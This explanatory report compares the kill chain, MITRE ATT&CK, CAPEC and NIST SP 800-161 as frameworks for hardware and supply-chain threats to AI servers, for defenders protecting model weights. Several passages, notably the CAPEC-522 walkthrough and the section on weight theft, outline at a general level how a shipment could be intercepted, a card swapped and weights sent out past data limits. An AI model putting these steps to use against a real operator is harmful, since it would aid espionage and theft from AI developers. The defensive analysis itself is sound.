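# CAPEC, NIST SP 800-161 and MITRE's System of Trust as models of physical and hardware threats to AI

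## How AI hardware can be tampered with, and how kill chains describe an attack

Hardware tampering means secretly altering or replacing computing equipment, or attacking it in place, to steal from its owner, spy on them or harm them. AI developers have particular reason to worry because the servers that train and run their models pass through many companies in several countries before reaching a data centre, where they hold the models' weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

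Security specialists describe attacks using frameworks, which are shared lists or models of what attackers do and how to stop them. The kill chain, one of the best known, divides an attack into successive stages, any of which a defender may interrupt. It was designed for intrusions over computer networks. Other frameworks deal more directly with equipment and suppliers. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), a catalogue of ways to attack, and the System of Trust, a set of questions for judging suppliers and products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-161, its guidance on supply-chain risk. RAND, a research institute, has drawn up lists specific to AI. The choice of framework matters because a company that plans its defence around network intrusions may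 never open its servers to check for tampering.

Tampering takes money, patience and access, so the most likely attackers are states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies, plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect such an attacker to use supply-chain compromise and physical intrusion, among other routes. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), hardware backdoors need not concern most defenders, but they matter a great deal for a data centre that rival states must both trust, because any of the many firms in the chip supply chain could have introduced one.

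### The chain of custody of an AI server

An AI server contains several computers and other components that an attacker could target. The accelerator, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, sits beside high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. A network card moves data between servers. A management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, lets administrators restart and reprogram the machine remotely, even when its main processor is off. Most of these parts run their own firmware, low-level software that is stored in the device, starts before the operating system and is largely invisible to it. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) list the chips in Nvidia's current Rubin generation of equipment: an accelerator, a general-purpose processor, a network card, another processor called BlueField-4 and two kinds of switch.

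The chain of custody is the sequence of parties that hold a piece of equipment from design to disposal. An accelerator begins as a design file at a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. An insider there, or an intruder on the company's network, could add a hidden circuit to the file. Every chip made from the file would then contain the circuit, but the attacker would have very little control over who received those chips. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that weaknesses introduced before fabrication can stay undetected into deployment.

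Very few firms handle the design at the fabrication stage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication and that the Taiwanese company TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that binds logic and memory into a working accelerator. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, share the market for high-bandwidth memory. This concentration leaves few sites to guard, but a buyer who distrusts one of them has almost no alternatives. Thiergart and colleagues rate an attacker at this step as especially dangerous, because a backdoor built into the chip bypasses every other security mechanism. Altering a finished chip is harder, because *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the features of advanced accelerators are too small for most common ion-beam circuit-editing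 tools to resolve.

Board assembly and integration need no such precision. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Inventec mount chips on boards and build servers for other companies' brands, while Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and others sell servers under their own. A person with access to the line could solder an extra chip to a board, substitute a network card or load altered firmware into the management controller. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes server assembly as much harder to trace than the earlier steps, because each rack holds thousands of cheaper components and the work is spread over Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. For NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, more than a million rack components from 25 factory sites come together in Taiwan. Assembly locations also change.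 In July 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron opened a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, to build NVIDIA systems. Such a move can bring a step closer to the buyer, but NIST counts a change of factory location among the reasons to inspect equipment, because it brings in new people and premises.

Freight companies, warehouses and customs officers then hold the server for days or weeks, and for the first time the crate may carry the name of its final user. An attacker targeting one particular AI company no longer has to corrupt a whole product line, and can instead divert one shipment, open the crate, alter or replace something inside, and close it again.

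At the data centre, the operator's staff and contractors install the machine. The operator is often not the company whose weights will run on it. Carpinelli and colleagues noted in January 2026 that several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not own large data centres and rent computing capacity instead. The developer, which has the most to lose, may therefore never take custody of the server and has to rely on someone else's checks. Thiergart and colleagues ask organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The test checks, among other things, whether the device rejects unsigned firmware and whether it can prove what hardware and firmware it is running with a signed statement, called an attestation. Sampling works for flaws present in every chip, but it could easily miss one altered server in a delivery of thousands. That is a reason for the physical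 inspections they also demand, in which organisations examine critical components with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards.

Repairs bring hardware back into the supply chain, because technicians install replacement cards and send the failed ones to a manufacturer or workshop. An attacker could pose as maintenance staff to open a rack without arousing suspicion, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes access rules to stop maintenance from disguising tampering. When the machine is retired, a recycler or reseller takes it away. The accelerator's memory loses its contents without power, but storage drives keep theirs, and a management controller may keep passwords. Discarded chips can also be resold as new and enter another buyer's supply chain.

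### Kinds of threat and kinds of loss

Four terms cover most of what can go wrong on this journey. Interdiction is the secret interception of equipment between seller and buyer to alter, replace or track it. An implant is hardware or firmware added to a device, without its owner's knowledge, to spy on, control or damage it. A counterfeit is a part or device passed off as the product of a company that did not make or approve it. A close-access attack requires the attacker, or a device the attacker has placed, to be physically at or near the target.

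The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Interdiction refers to when in the supply chain it happens, an implant to the object added, a counterfeit to a false claim of origin, and close access to where the attacker is. An attacker may interdict a server to add an implant, or add the same implant by close access a year later. Many counterfeits are made only to sell a poor part at full price, not to spy. They still matter to a defender because a purchasing process that lets them in would also let in a malicious part.

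The attacker's goal matters as much as the method. Someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once, but has to get very large files out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues use the size of the files in one of their main defences, a hardware limit on how much data can flow out of the protected area. The limit does not stop a thief who carries out a drive or reads the data inside the server. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack in which people with physical access extracted entire models from the unencrypted traffic between a server's processor and its accelerator.

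Surveillance involves taking less data than stealing a model's weights, but over a longer time. An attacker may want only encryption keys, users' questions or experimental results, and could send these out slowly enough to stay under a data limit set to stop theft of the weights. Sabotage may require no outgoing data at all. A hidden circuit could spoil calculations during training, or disable a chip on a set date, and stay inactive until then. Even protective hardware can be used for these purposes. The security circuits proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would let an authority switch off AI chips, and their design has to prevent an attacker from using them to block legitimate work, leak data or manipulate results. The attacker's aim also affects budgets, because in the draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues, a facility's building requirements depend on whether its owner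 fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage too.

### The kill chain

The phrase "kill chain" comes from the US military, which divides an attack on a target into finding it, fixing its location, tracking it, targeting it, engaging it and assessing the result. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, adapted the idea to intrusions into computer networks. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, a US arms manufacturer that well-funded groups repeatedly targeted to steal secrets. They argued that the usual response to incidents started too late, after the attacker was in, and assumed that the cause was a fixable flaw. They instead divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they illustrated with emails the company received in March 2009.

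| Stage | What the intruder does | The first email of March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | The sender picked five employees and copied a genuine form from an aerospace society's website |
| Weaponization | Joins an exploit and a remote-access program in one deliverable file | A PDF contained the form, the exploit and the installer of a backdoor |
| Delivery | Sends the file to the target | The email appeared to come from a real employee of the society |
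| Exploitation | Triggers the code, most often through a software flaw | The PDF used a flaw in Adobe's reader that Adobe had not yet patched |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine in order to stay there | The backdoor would have hidden in Internet Explorer's folder |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to a server outside and steers the backdoor by hand | The backdoor would have sent regular signals as ordinary web requests |
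| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | The intruder never got this far |

Defenders can use the table to stop an intruder at any stage, since the intruder must complete all of them, and to recognise later attempts by anything the intruder reuses. A second email arrived a day later with the same exploit. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, a new subject and an exploit unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders. But it came through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same backdoor as the first two, and the defenders blocked it on delivery. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that the persistence that makes such groups dangerous can also be used against them.

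The model fits hardware tampering poorly in several ways. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as requiring a payload that breaches a trusted boundary, but the victim of a tampered server buys the payload and brings it inside. Installation then comes before delivery, and exploitation may be unnecessary, since an implant can run without any flaw in the victim's software. The sixth stage, command and control, is still useful against implants that must communicate. Analysts who catch an intruder at a late stage work backwards through the earlier ones. In 2009 those stages had left traces in Lockheed Martin's own email, but tampering at a board factory or a freight warehouse would leave none there. The defensive measures listed for each stage are firewalls, patches, antivirus software and the like, plus a vigilant user who notices an odd email; none involves opening a machine. These gaps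 are not errors in the paper, which presented the model "in the context of computer espionage" and left its use in other fields to later research.

ATT&CK, which MITRE began in 2013, is a knowledge base of observed attacker behaviour. Many defenders use it alongside the kill chain, which is less detailed. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given point, such as obtaining passwords, and under each tactic MITRE lists techniques for achieving it. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion, whereas the kill chain's phases follow one another. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks in the version of 13 October 2026. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the entries come largely from publicly reported incidents, which keeps the catalogue realistic.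 Attacks that nobody has discovered, or that victims have kept quiet, are therefore less likely to appear, and secret alterations to hardware could easily go undiscovered or unreported.

ATT&CK includes hardware attacks under Initial Access, the tactic for getting into a network. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry revised in October 2025, lists shipment interdiction and the sale of modified or counterfeit products to legitimate distributors, but its examples and detection advice are almost all about software. A sub-entry covers hardware altered before the buyer receives it, a type of attack that CAPEC divides into many patterns. In that sub-entry, MITRE mentions servers as possible targets and recommends checking firmware and the integrity of the start-up process, and watching for unexpected changes in the hardware inventory. A separate entry, MITRE's *Hardware Additions*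 (2018), covers devices that an intruder plugs in on site. It documents one group using them, DarkVishnya, which connected cheap laptops and small computers to its victims' networks.

### Five questions for a framework

Naming a threat is only the beginning of help against it. A defender responsible for AI servers can put five questions to any framework.

1. Does it name the act? "Supply-chain attack" covers both a poisoned software update and a resoldered board, and the two call for different people and different tools.
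2. Does it place the act in the chain of custody? The answer tells the defender which company to question, and whether a check on arrival would come early enough.
3. Does it say what access, skill and resources the attacker needs? A circuit hidden in a chip design and a device plugged into a rack are both hardware attacks, but far more people could manage the second.
4. Does it connect the act to the loss feared? A limit on outgoing data may stop the theft of weights and leave sabotage untouched.
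5. Does it give the defender a check to carry out? "Verify your suppliers" is advice. Comparing a management controller's firmware with the maker's signed copy is a check, because somebody can do it on a given day and get a result.

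## CAPEC: a catalogue of attack patterns

Each attack pattern in CAPEC is a reusable description of one way to attack, and usually lists the resources and skills the attacker needs and some means of prevention. CAPEC has no fixed series of stages that every attack must pass through, so a defender can start with an attack at the factory or on the delivery lorry without first assuming an intruder on the network.

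### Levels and categories

MITRE writes attack patterns at three levels of detail and groups them under categories, which are only headings for patterns that have something in common. A meta pattern describes an approach abstractly, often without naming a technology. A standard pattern describes one specific technique. A detailed pattern applies a technique to a particular technology and, according to MITRE's *Supply Chain Risks*, sets out the complete sequence of steps. For example, Hardware Integrity Attack is a meta pattern for changes to equipment already in use. One standard pattern under it, Malicious Hardware Update, covers changes made during a repair or upgrade. Below it are detailed patterns for counterfeit parts and for altered parts sold on the grey market, outside the maker's authorised channels.

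Three of MITRE's categories deal with equipment: *Hardware* (24 meta patterns), *Supply Chain* (eight) and *Physical Security* (seven). The categories overlap, so they contain fewer than 39 different attacks. Hardware Integrity Attack appears in all three, and so does Excavation, which means probing a target for information. Many of the Hardware patterns, such as identity spoofing and privilege abuse, apply just as well to software.

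The physical-security category covers less than its name suggests. Its other five patterns are Bypassing Physical Security, Physical Theft, Obstruction, Reverse Engineering and Interception, which in CAPEC means eavesdropping on data, not seizing shipments. MITRE's *Physical Destruction of Device or Component* (2014) notes that CAPEC uses "physical security" for access to buildings and rooms. CWE, MITRE's companion list of product weaknesses, uses the same term for access to components. A defender worried about someone probing an open server will find more in the Hardware category, whose summary mentions sensors placed on a motherboard to read data crossing the system bus. Researchers have since read the memory of running servers in much the same way.

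Some of CAPEC's ratings are a poor guide for AI companies. Akaoma's *CAPEC-507 Physical Theft*, a copy of MITRE's entry, rates device theft as low in both likelihood and severity, yet warns that most protections fail against a thief with enough time. Low severity may be right for an office laptop but not for a storage drive that holds a leading model's weights, unless the weights are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere.

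### The supply chain, phase by phase

A CAPEC view is a selection of patterns arranged for one purpose. In September 2022 MITRE added the Supply Chain Risks view, which covers the phases of equipment's life from design to disposal. MITRE's *Disposal* (2022) traces these phases to a 2018 document from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| Phase | Patterns | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
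| Design | 7 | Altered specifications, requirements and documents, and altered programs for reprogrammable chips |
| Development and production | 20 | Malicious chips, counterfeit parts, altered firmware and many kinds of software tampering |
| Distribution | 4 | Replaced hardware, implanted software and rogue procedures at an integration facility, under one meta pattern |
| Acquisition and deployment | 1 | False data entered while someone configures the system |
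| Sustainment | 35 | 17 new patterns for updates, repairs and attacks on installed equipment, plus 18 repeated from earlier phases |
| Disposal | 1 | Data recovered from discarded devices |

The view contains 50 patterns, counting each repeated pattern once, although MITRE gives the total as 51. Either figure is less than a tenth of the patterns in CAPEC.

In most of the design patterns, an attacker changes a document, such as a specification or a requirement, and the manufacturer then builds the flaw into the product. In one, the altered document lets a restricted customer receive technology that the maker should have disabled. This could apply to AI chips sold in reduced versions because of export controls. MITRE's *Modification During Manufacture* calls deliberate manipulation of design specifications the greatest risk in manufacturing. It adds that researchers have produced malicious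 functions with fewer than ten transistors, on chips that contain billions.

Twenty patterns for development and production look like thorough coverage of factories, but most of them concern software. Four are about disguising where a software package comes from or how popular it is. Only five are specifically about hardware:

- substituting a part while the product is still in development
- adding a counterfeit part during assembly
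- infiltrating the hardware development environment
- building malicious functions into a custom chip
- altering a chip's program during manufacture

A sixth covers an altered BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer.

CAPEC covers distribution, the stage where an attacker can single out one buyer's crate, in the least detail relative to its importance. The meta pattern, Manipulation During Distribution, has three standard patterns beneath it: Malicious Hardware Component Replacement (CAPEC-522), Malicious Software Implanted (CAPEC-523) and Rogue Integration Procedures (CAPEC-524). None of the three has detailed patterns below it. Intercepting a shipment to swap a network card fits CAPEC-522, and loading altered firmware fits CAPEC-523. Hiding a tracking device in the crate, or soldering on an extra chip without replacing anything, fits only the meta pattern, which is too general to indicate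 what to check.

The only pattern in the acquisition and deployment phase is about false data, so the phase does not cover physical installation, such as a contractor putting a server into a rack. The closest match, Physically Hacking Hardware, is listed under sustainment and describes an attacker who gets past access controls and changes or replaces a component in installed equipment. Server Motherboard Compromise is also listed only under sustainment, although its description includes malware inserted during development. Anyone who reads only the phase they are responsible for will miss patterns that apply to them.

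The disposal phase contains one pattern, MITRE's *Retrieve Data from Decommissioned Devices*. MITRE rates removing a storage drive as medium skill, and mounting a circuit board and extracting data from individual chips as high skill. In the example, a company hired to destroy drives has an employee who copies some of them first. MITRE's suggested remedies include hiring a specialised destruction service, which the victim in the example had done, and overwriting the drives before they leave the building, which would have stopped the thief. The phase has no pattern for discarded chips that someone resells as new, so it covers the risk to the old owner but not to the next buyer.

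### Malicious Hardware Component Replacement

The pattern closest to the interdiction of an AI server is MITRE's *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement*. In this attack, an adversary replaces legitimate hardware with counterfeit or tampered hardware in the distribution channel, either to cause disruption or to allow "additional compromise" once the system is in use. MITRE rates its likelihood as low and its severity as high. The likelihood rating dates from 2015 and covers victims in general, so it is of little use for judging the risk to a company that already expects a state to target it.

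The execution flow has four steps in three phases.

1. **Explore: choose the hardware.** The adversary studies datasheets, or buys a system and reads the identification numbers on its chips, to find a component worth replacing.
2. **Explore: find a gap in the supply chain.** The adversary buys a system to watch how it travels and identifies the warehouses where such systems wait.
3. **Experiment: test the replacement.** The adversary designs or obtains a component that does the original's job and something extra, and tries it in a purchased system.
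4. **Exploit: make the swap.** The adversary substitutes the component before the system reaches the victim.

Three of the four steps involve buying a system like the victim's. This is difficult if the system is a rack of the newest accelerators, but hardly so for the well-funded attackers that Thiergart and colleagues plan for. A manufacturer could also notice an unexplained buyer of a rare configuration, which gives the defender a warning sign that the kill chain does not.

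The attack requires physical access to the system after it leaves the manufacturer and before the victim deploys it. It also requires advanced knowledge of the system's design and the ability to make replacement hardware, both rated as high-level skills. For an AI server, hardly anyone could manufacture a working substitute for a current accelerator, because so few factories can produce one. A network card or a management controller is a far more practical target for replacement. An attacker could also alter a genuine accelerator board and put it back.

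MITRE lists three mitigations: vetted and insured couriers, anti-tamper devices, and tamper-evident packaging with an inspection on arrival. All three protect the shipment in transit, and the buyer's inspection looks for signs of tampering, so none of them would expose a replacement card in a carefully resealed box. To detect the swap, the buyer would have to examine the card itself, for instance by comparing its firmware with the maker's signed copy or by requesting an attestation from it.

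In the example, an adversary intercepts a purchased system and replaces "a math processor card" with one that works identically but lets the adversary communicate with the system remotely. The example fits AI equipment well because an accelerator is, in effect, a math processor card. The remaining fields contain a link to ATT&CK, references and a change history. The entry describes how the card gets into the system, but it lacks the consequences field that some CAPEC entries use to state what kind of harm follows. A defender therefore can't tell from the entry whether the attack threatens the weights, the users' data or the training run.

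This standard pattern has more practical content than several detailed patterns, although by MITRE's definition the detailed patterns should have more. *Hardware Component Substitution During Baselining* and *Counterfeit Hardware Component Inserted During Product Assembly* contain no sequence of steps. Each has two entries under mitigations, one of which is only a warning that hardware attacks are hard to detect. *Hardware Component Substitution* has neither steps nor mitigations.

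### Seven patterns, one ATT&CK technique

MITRE links many CAPEC patterns to techniques in ATT&CK so that users can move between the catalogues. At least seven patterns link to the ATT&CK sub-technique for a compromised hardware supply chain (T1195.003). Three of the seven concern ASICs or other chips at the design and manufacturing stage. Some AI accelerators are ASICs, which are chips designed for one particular use.

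| CAPEC pattern | Phase in the supply-chain view | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for ASIC Functionality Maliciously Altered (671) | Design | The written requirements for the chip |
| ASIC With Malicious Functionality (539) | Development, sustainment | The chip's development environment |
| Malicious Code Implanted During Chip Programming (672) | Development | The programming step of chip manufacture |
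| Hardware Component Substitution During Baselining (516) | Development | The development facility, or its supply of parts |
| Counterfeit Hardware Component Inserted During Product Assembly (520) | Development | The assembly process, or its supply of parts |
| Malicious Hardware Component Replacement (522) | Distribution | The system between factory and customer |
| Hardware Component Substitution (531) | Sustainment | The system, or the facility that stores its parts |

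The mapping to ATT&CK omits everything in the table's second and third columns. All seven patterns become the manipulation of hardware before the final consumer receives it, so a defender who starts from ATT&CK cannot tell whether to question a chip designer, a factory or a courier.

The attacks in MITRE's examples differ widely. The malicious ASIC attack begins with a malicious attachment and gives the attacker remote control of the chip developer's system, so a kill chain would fit it quite well. In the altered-requirements example, the attacker singles out one customer's order, which is possible with a custom accelerator because it may go to a single AI company. In the chip-programming example, an insider adds a malicious instruction after the circuitry has passed its tests, and repeating those tests would not reveal the change.

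The link from Hardware Component Substitution, one of the seven, is also doubtful. The attack happens directly on the system, and until 2015 the pattern's title ended with "After Installation", but the ATT&CK sub-entry covers only tampering before receipt. CIRCL's *CAPEC Details*, a copy of the entry for Hardware Integrity Attack, shows that this meta pattern above it links instead to Hardware Additions, the ATT&CK technique for devices that an intruder plugs in on site. A company that records incidents only by ATT&CK number could therefore file a card swapped in a warehouse and a card swapped in its own data hall under the same heading, though different people guard the two places.

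### John Miller's report for the Defense Department

Much of CAPEC's supply-chain material comes from *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013). MITRE wrote this report for the US Defense Department's systems engineering office to help people who buy weapons and other military systems foresee tampering. It describes 41 attack patterns using the same 12 attributes, including the point of attack, the phase of the purchase, what the attacker does and how, who the attacker is likely to be, the goal and the impact.

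Six months later, in June 2014, MITRE added a batch of hardware and supply-chain patterns to CAPEC, several in nearly Miller's words. For example, Miller's pattern A2 became CAPEC-522. In it, an adversary intercepts hardware on its way from a legitimate supplier and replaces it with a counterfeit or tampered version. All of that entry's mitigations come from two countermeasures Miller proposed, trusted shipping and the prevention or detection of tampering. MITRE left out other ideas from the report that bear on interception. One was Miller's recommendation that buyers conceal who will use a component by buying standard stock in bulk or through a blind purchase, which Miller rated as cheap and significantly effective. A company that orders accelerators by the thousand would struggle to stay anonymous, but it could still hide which crates contain the accelerators meant for its most sensitive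 models.

The evidence behind the 41 patterns is uneven. Four, including A2, are based on NIST SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide that lists examples of hostile acts. Eight more come mainly from another MITRE catalogue and six from CAPEC itself, which at the time dealt mostly with ways to exploit software. Only four cite news stories or web posts. For the other 19, Miller names no document and refers to multiple sources, including interviews with practitioners. Because Miller drew on CAPEC and CAPEC then drew on Miller, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

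However, a catalogue of secret tampering could hardly rely on published incidents, as ATT&CK largely does. Experienced buyers and engineers can say where they would attack, which helps in planning a defence even when nobody can prove that such an attack has happened.

Miller's report covers only malicious insertion, in which someone puts altered hardware, software, firmware or information into a system while its owner is buying or maintaining it. It excludes network, insider and physical attacks on a system in operation, as well as "malicious extraction", the loss of advanced technology or intellectual property from the supply chain. It also excludes tampering with secondary support systems, such as malicious code in a shipping and receiving system. An attacker might use such code to send an AI company's shipment to the wrong warehouse for a night.

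CAPEC is broader than Miller's report, since it also has patterns for theft, hacking installed hardware and recovering data from discarded devices. But the patterns that came from the report still have its limits and end when the altered part is in place.

### Theft of weights

A new server has no weights on it while it is in transit, so someone who intercepts it to steal a model is preparing for a theft that will happen weeks or months later, after the owner has installed the machine and loaded the model. Miller's limits cover this preparation but not the theft itself, which is when the owner of the weights suffers the loss. For example, the report includes implanting a backdoor during development or maintenance but excludes exploiting it afterwards.

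Miller's list of goals has a related gap. Each pattern can have up to four goals: disruption, corruption, disclosure and destruction. Stealing weights would count as disclosure. For A2, the interception pattern, Miller marked disruption and corruption but not disclosure. Of the 19 patterns that involve hardware, 18 have corruption as a goal and only five have disclosure. Those five are a motherboard carrying malware, a processor with a secret backdoor, a chip substituted on the orders of an insider, a malicious ASIC and altered parts on the grey market.

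Miller suggested that users sort the catalogue by the attributes that matter to them. If an AI company sorted it for hardware attacks that can happen in transit and aim at disclosure, only A5 would remain. In this pattern, malware sits in the flash memory of a replacement server motherboard. Miller's source was a 2010 web post about infected motherboards that Dell had shipped. The pattern is relevant because an interceptor could load the same kind of malware into an AI server. But the company would have excluded A2 and every other pattern for parts swapped in transit, and it might conclude that a replaced network card threatens only its uptime.

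The blank for disclosure in A2 is weak evidence that interceptors do not steal data. Miller wrote that the impact of A2 can vary widely with the capability of the substituted hardware. A card that can corrupt a system could often copy data from it too, and documented interceptions were for spying. Disclosure is more likely missing because the report was written for weapons programmes, whose managers most feared that a system would fail or misbehave in use. Someone adapting the catalogue for AI should add disclosure to A2 and the other transit patterns before sorting any of its entries.

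CAPEC has no such marks on 522, so the entry isn't wrong on this point, but it doesn't give the right answer either. The summary of the Supply Chain category names espionage and the theft of critical data or technology as purposes of these attacks, but the entry itself does not. A defender therefore has to work out how a swapped card leads to stolen weights. The card contacts the attacker, gains access to the memory or storage that holds the weights, and sends them out past any limits the facility imposes. Kill chains and ATT&CK describe these steps better because they cover communication with an implant and the removal of data. CAPEC is stronger on how the implant got there, so a plan against this kind of theft needs both.

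### The state of the catalogue

CAPEC has not changed for almost four years. MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) records the release of version 3.9 on 24 January 2023, with four new patterns, 56 updated ones and 559 in total. MITRE surveyed CAPEC's users the following month, thanked them on 13 March, and posted nothing after that. In December 2026 the entry for CAPEC-522 was still labelled version 3.9. The updates stopped abruptly after MITRE had released five versions between June 2021 and January 2023 and held the first meeting of CAPEC's users in February 2022, with sessions on hardware and supply-chain risk.

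It is fair to call the catalogue stale, especially its links to ATT&CK. MITRE last updated them for ATT&CK 12.0 and has revised ATT&CK repeatedly since, most recently in October 2026. Mistakes also remain in the catalogue. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden microchips on server motherboards, which the companies named in the story denied. MITRE added the report to the entry on counterfeit parts in 2022 as an established discovery, and nobody has corrected the entry.

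Defenders of CAPEC can reply that hardware methods change slowly. A patch can make a software attack obsolete, but it can't stop someone from opening a crate and swapping a card. Miller's account of interception needs no revision after 13 years. The Hardware category's summary, which MITRE last edited in 2015, mentions reading data from the system bus, and researchers have since carried out such attacks on servers used for confidential AI work.

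The reply holds for the acts themselves at CAPEC's level of generality, but not for finer detail. MITRE's *Hardware Supply Chain*, an entry taken from SPARTA (a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft), includes leaving a chip's debugging ports active and disabling its security fuses, which are tiny links that permanently lock the chip's settings. An inspector could check an accelerator for both, but CAPEC's supply-chain view has no pattern for either.

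Defences have changed faster than attacks. The mitigations for CAPEC-522 come almost word for word from a 2013 report and do not mention attestation. An AI company can still use CAPEC to list the ways someone might tamper with its equipment, but it will have to find most of the checks elsewhere. NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk has many more.

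## NIST SP 800-161: controls for supply-chain risk

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) sets out more than 200 controls for organisations that buy technology. In NIST's usage, a control is a specified safeguard that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check. Unlike CAPEC's patterns, which describe what an attacker does, the controls describe what the buyer has to do, such as inspecting a component whether or not anyone has tampered with it. NIST calls this work cybersecurity supply-chain risk management, or C-SCRM.

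### Whom the guidance binds

NIST issued the first version of SP 800-161 in 2015 and Revision 1 in May 2022. A November 2024 update, which NIST described as an errata release, clarified advice on vulnerability reports and lists of software components and corrected some numbering. In December 2025 NIST added a fillable copy of the questionnaire that Boyens and colleagues provide for planning an assessment, and in March 2026 Revision 1 was still the current version. A companion guide, *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026), followed in June 2026 and covers the C-SCRM plan for a single system alongside its security and privacy plans.

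NIST wrote SP 800-161 for US federal agencies, whose information-security standards it sets by law. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, which include those holding classified information, unless the officials responsible for them approve. Other organisations may use it voluntarily, but an AI company could be bound by contract, because SP 800-161 calls for agencies to impose many of the controls on their main contractors, who must then pass them on to subcontractors. An agency that rents cloud computing first applies FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security programme, and then uses SP 800-161 for whatever FedRAMP leaves out. Draft security standards for AI companies also reuse NIST's controls.

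Nearly all the controls in SP 800-161 come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. The fifth revision of SP 800-53 introduced a family of controls for supply-chain risk, labelled SR. SP 800-161 gives advice on applying the catalogue to suppliers and adds two controls, an inventory of suppliers (SR-13) and the sharing of maintenance data (MA-8).

### Three levels and four steps

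NIST SP 800-161 divides cybersecurity supply-chain risk management (C-SCRM) between three levels of an organisation. Senior leaders at the enterprise level set a strategy and decide how much risk to accept. Managers at the mission and business level adapt that strategy to their own programmes. At the operational level, the people who run a particular system write and carry out its C-SCRM plan. In an AI data-centre company, the board might decide that theft of model weights is the loss it fears most and pay for inspections. The purchasing team would then choose which sellers to allow and what to put in their contracts, and staff at each site would open and inspect the deliveries.

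All three levels repeat the same four steps:

1. Frame the risk: state the organisation's assumptions, its constraints and the amount of risk it will tolerate.
2. Assess it: work out which components matter most, who might attack them, how likely that is and how much harm would follow.
3. Respond: choose controls and adapt them to the system.
4. Monitor: check whether the controls work and whether anything has changed, such as a supplier's factory or freight company.

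Defenders use a kill chain when they have signs of an intrusion, because it tracks the intruder's progress. The four steps cover the buyer's decisions for as long as it owns the equipment, so they give an operator a reason to open a server even when its network looks normal.

### Choosing suppliers and tracing parts

Under the control on supplier assessment (SR-6), buyers should consider anything that bears on a supplier's security, quality or trustworthiness, and judge all suppliers on the same basic factors. Before ordering, an AI data-centre operator would ask every server maker who owns the company, where it builds its boards, who does its repairs and whether counterfeits have ever turned up in its products, and would record the source of each answer. The supplier inventory needs to cover only the first tier, the companies that sell directly to the operator. The factory that solders the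 boards may be two or three tiers further back, so an operator worried about implants would have to extend the list.

Provenance (SR-4) is the record of where a component came from and who has held it since. For every accelerator, network card and management controller, the operator would record the serial number, the factory, the seller, each carrier and the date of each handover. But most of the advice under this control is about lists of software components, and it does not explain how to trace a circuit board. The operator may also be unable to get the records. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* (2026) reports that organisations following NIST's guidelines struggle to get the provenance they need. NIST now proposes linked digital records that would let suppliers vouch for their products without revealing trade secrets. NIST's *Workshop Report on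 Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) reports that specialists who met in January 2026 also included provenance and guidance for AI hardware among their priorities.

### Delivery

Three controls apply to equipment in transit. One, PE-16 (delivery and removal), covers security during transport and the checking of components on arrival. Another, PE-20, calls for buyers to track equipment between companies and in storage, partly to prevent anyone from diverting it and substituting a counterfeit. This is one of the few places where SP 800-161 describes something close to interdiction. An operator could fit each crate with a tracker and a numbered seal, compare the tracker's log with the planned route, and set aside any crate that made an unexplained stop. The log would not reveal tampering in a warehouse where the crate was scheduled to stay overnight.

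The third control (SC-30) is concealment and misdirection. Efficient deliveries are predictable, which makes them easier to intercept, so Boyens and colleagues suggest switching carriers and routes at random. They also suggest sending critical components to a trusted depot to hide who will use them, an aim they share with Miller. An AI operator could have its racks delivered to a depot under another company's name and choose after they arrive which rack will hold its most valuable model.

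### Tampering, inspection and authenticity

Tamper resistance and detection (SR-9) should cover at least the critical components. An operator would use the purchase contract to require features such as a case that records when someone opens it and a management controller that rejects firmware without the maker's signature. Under a related control (PE-3(5)), the buyer asks whether the supplier's own suppliers use such protection.

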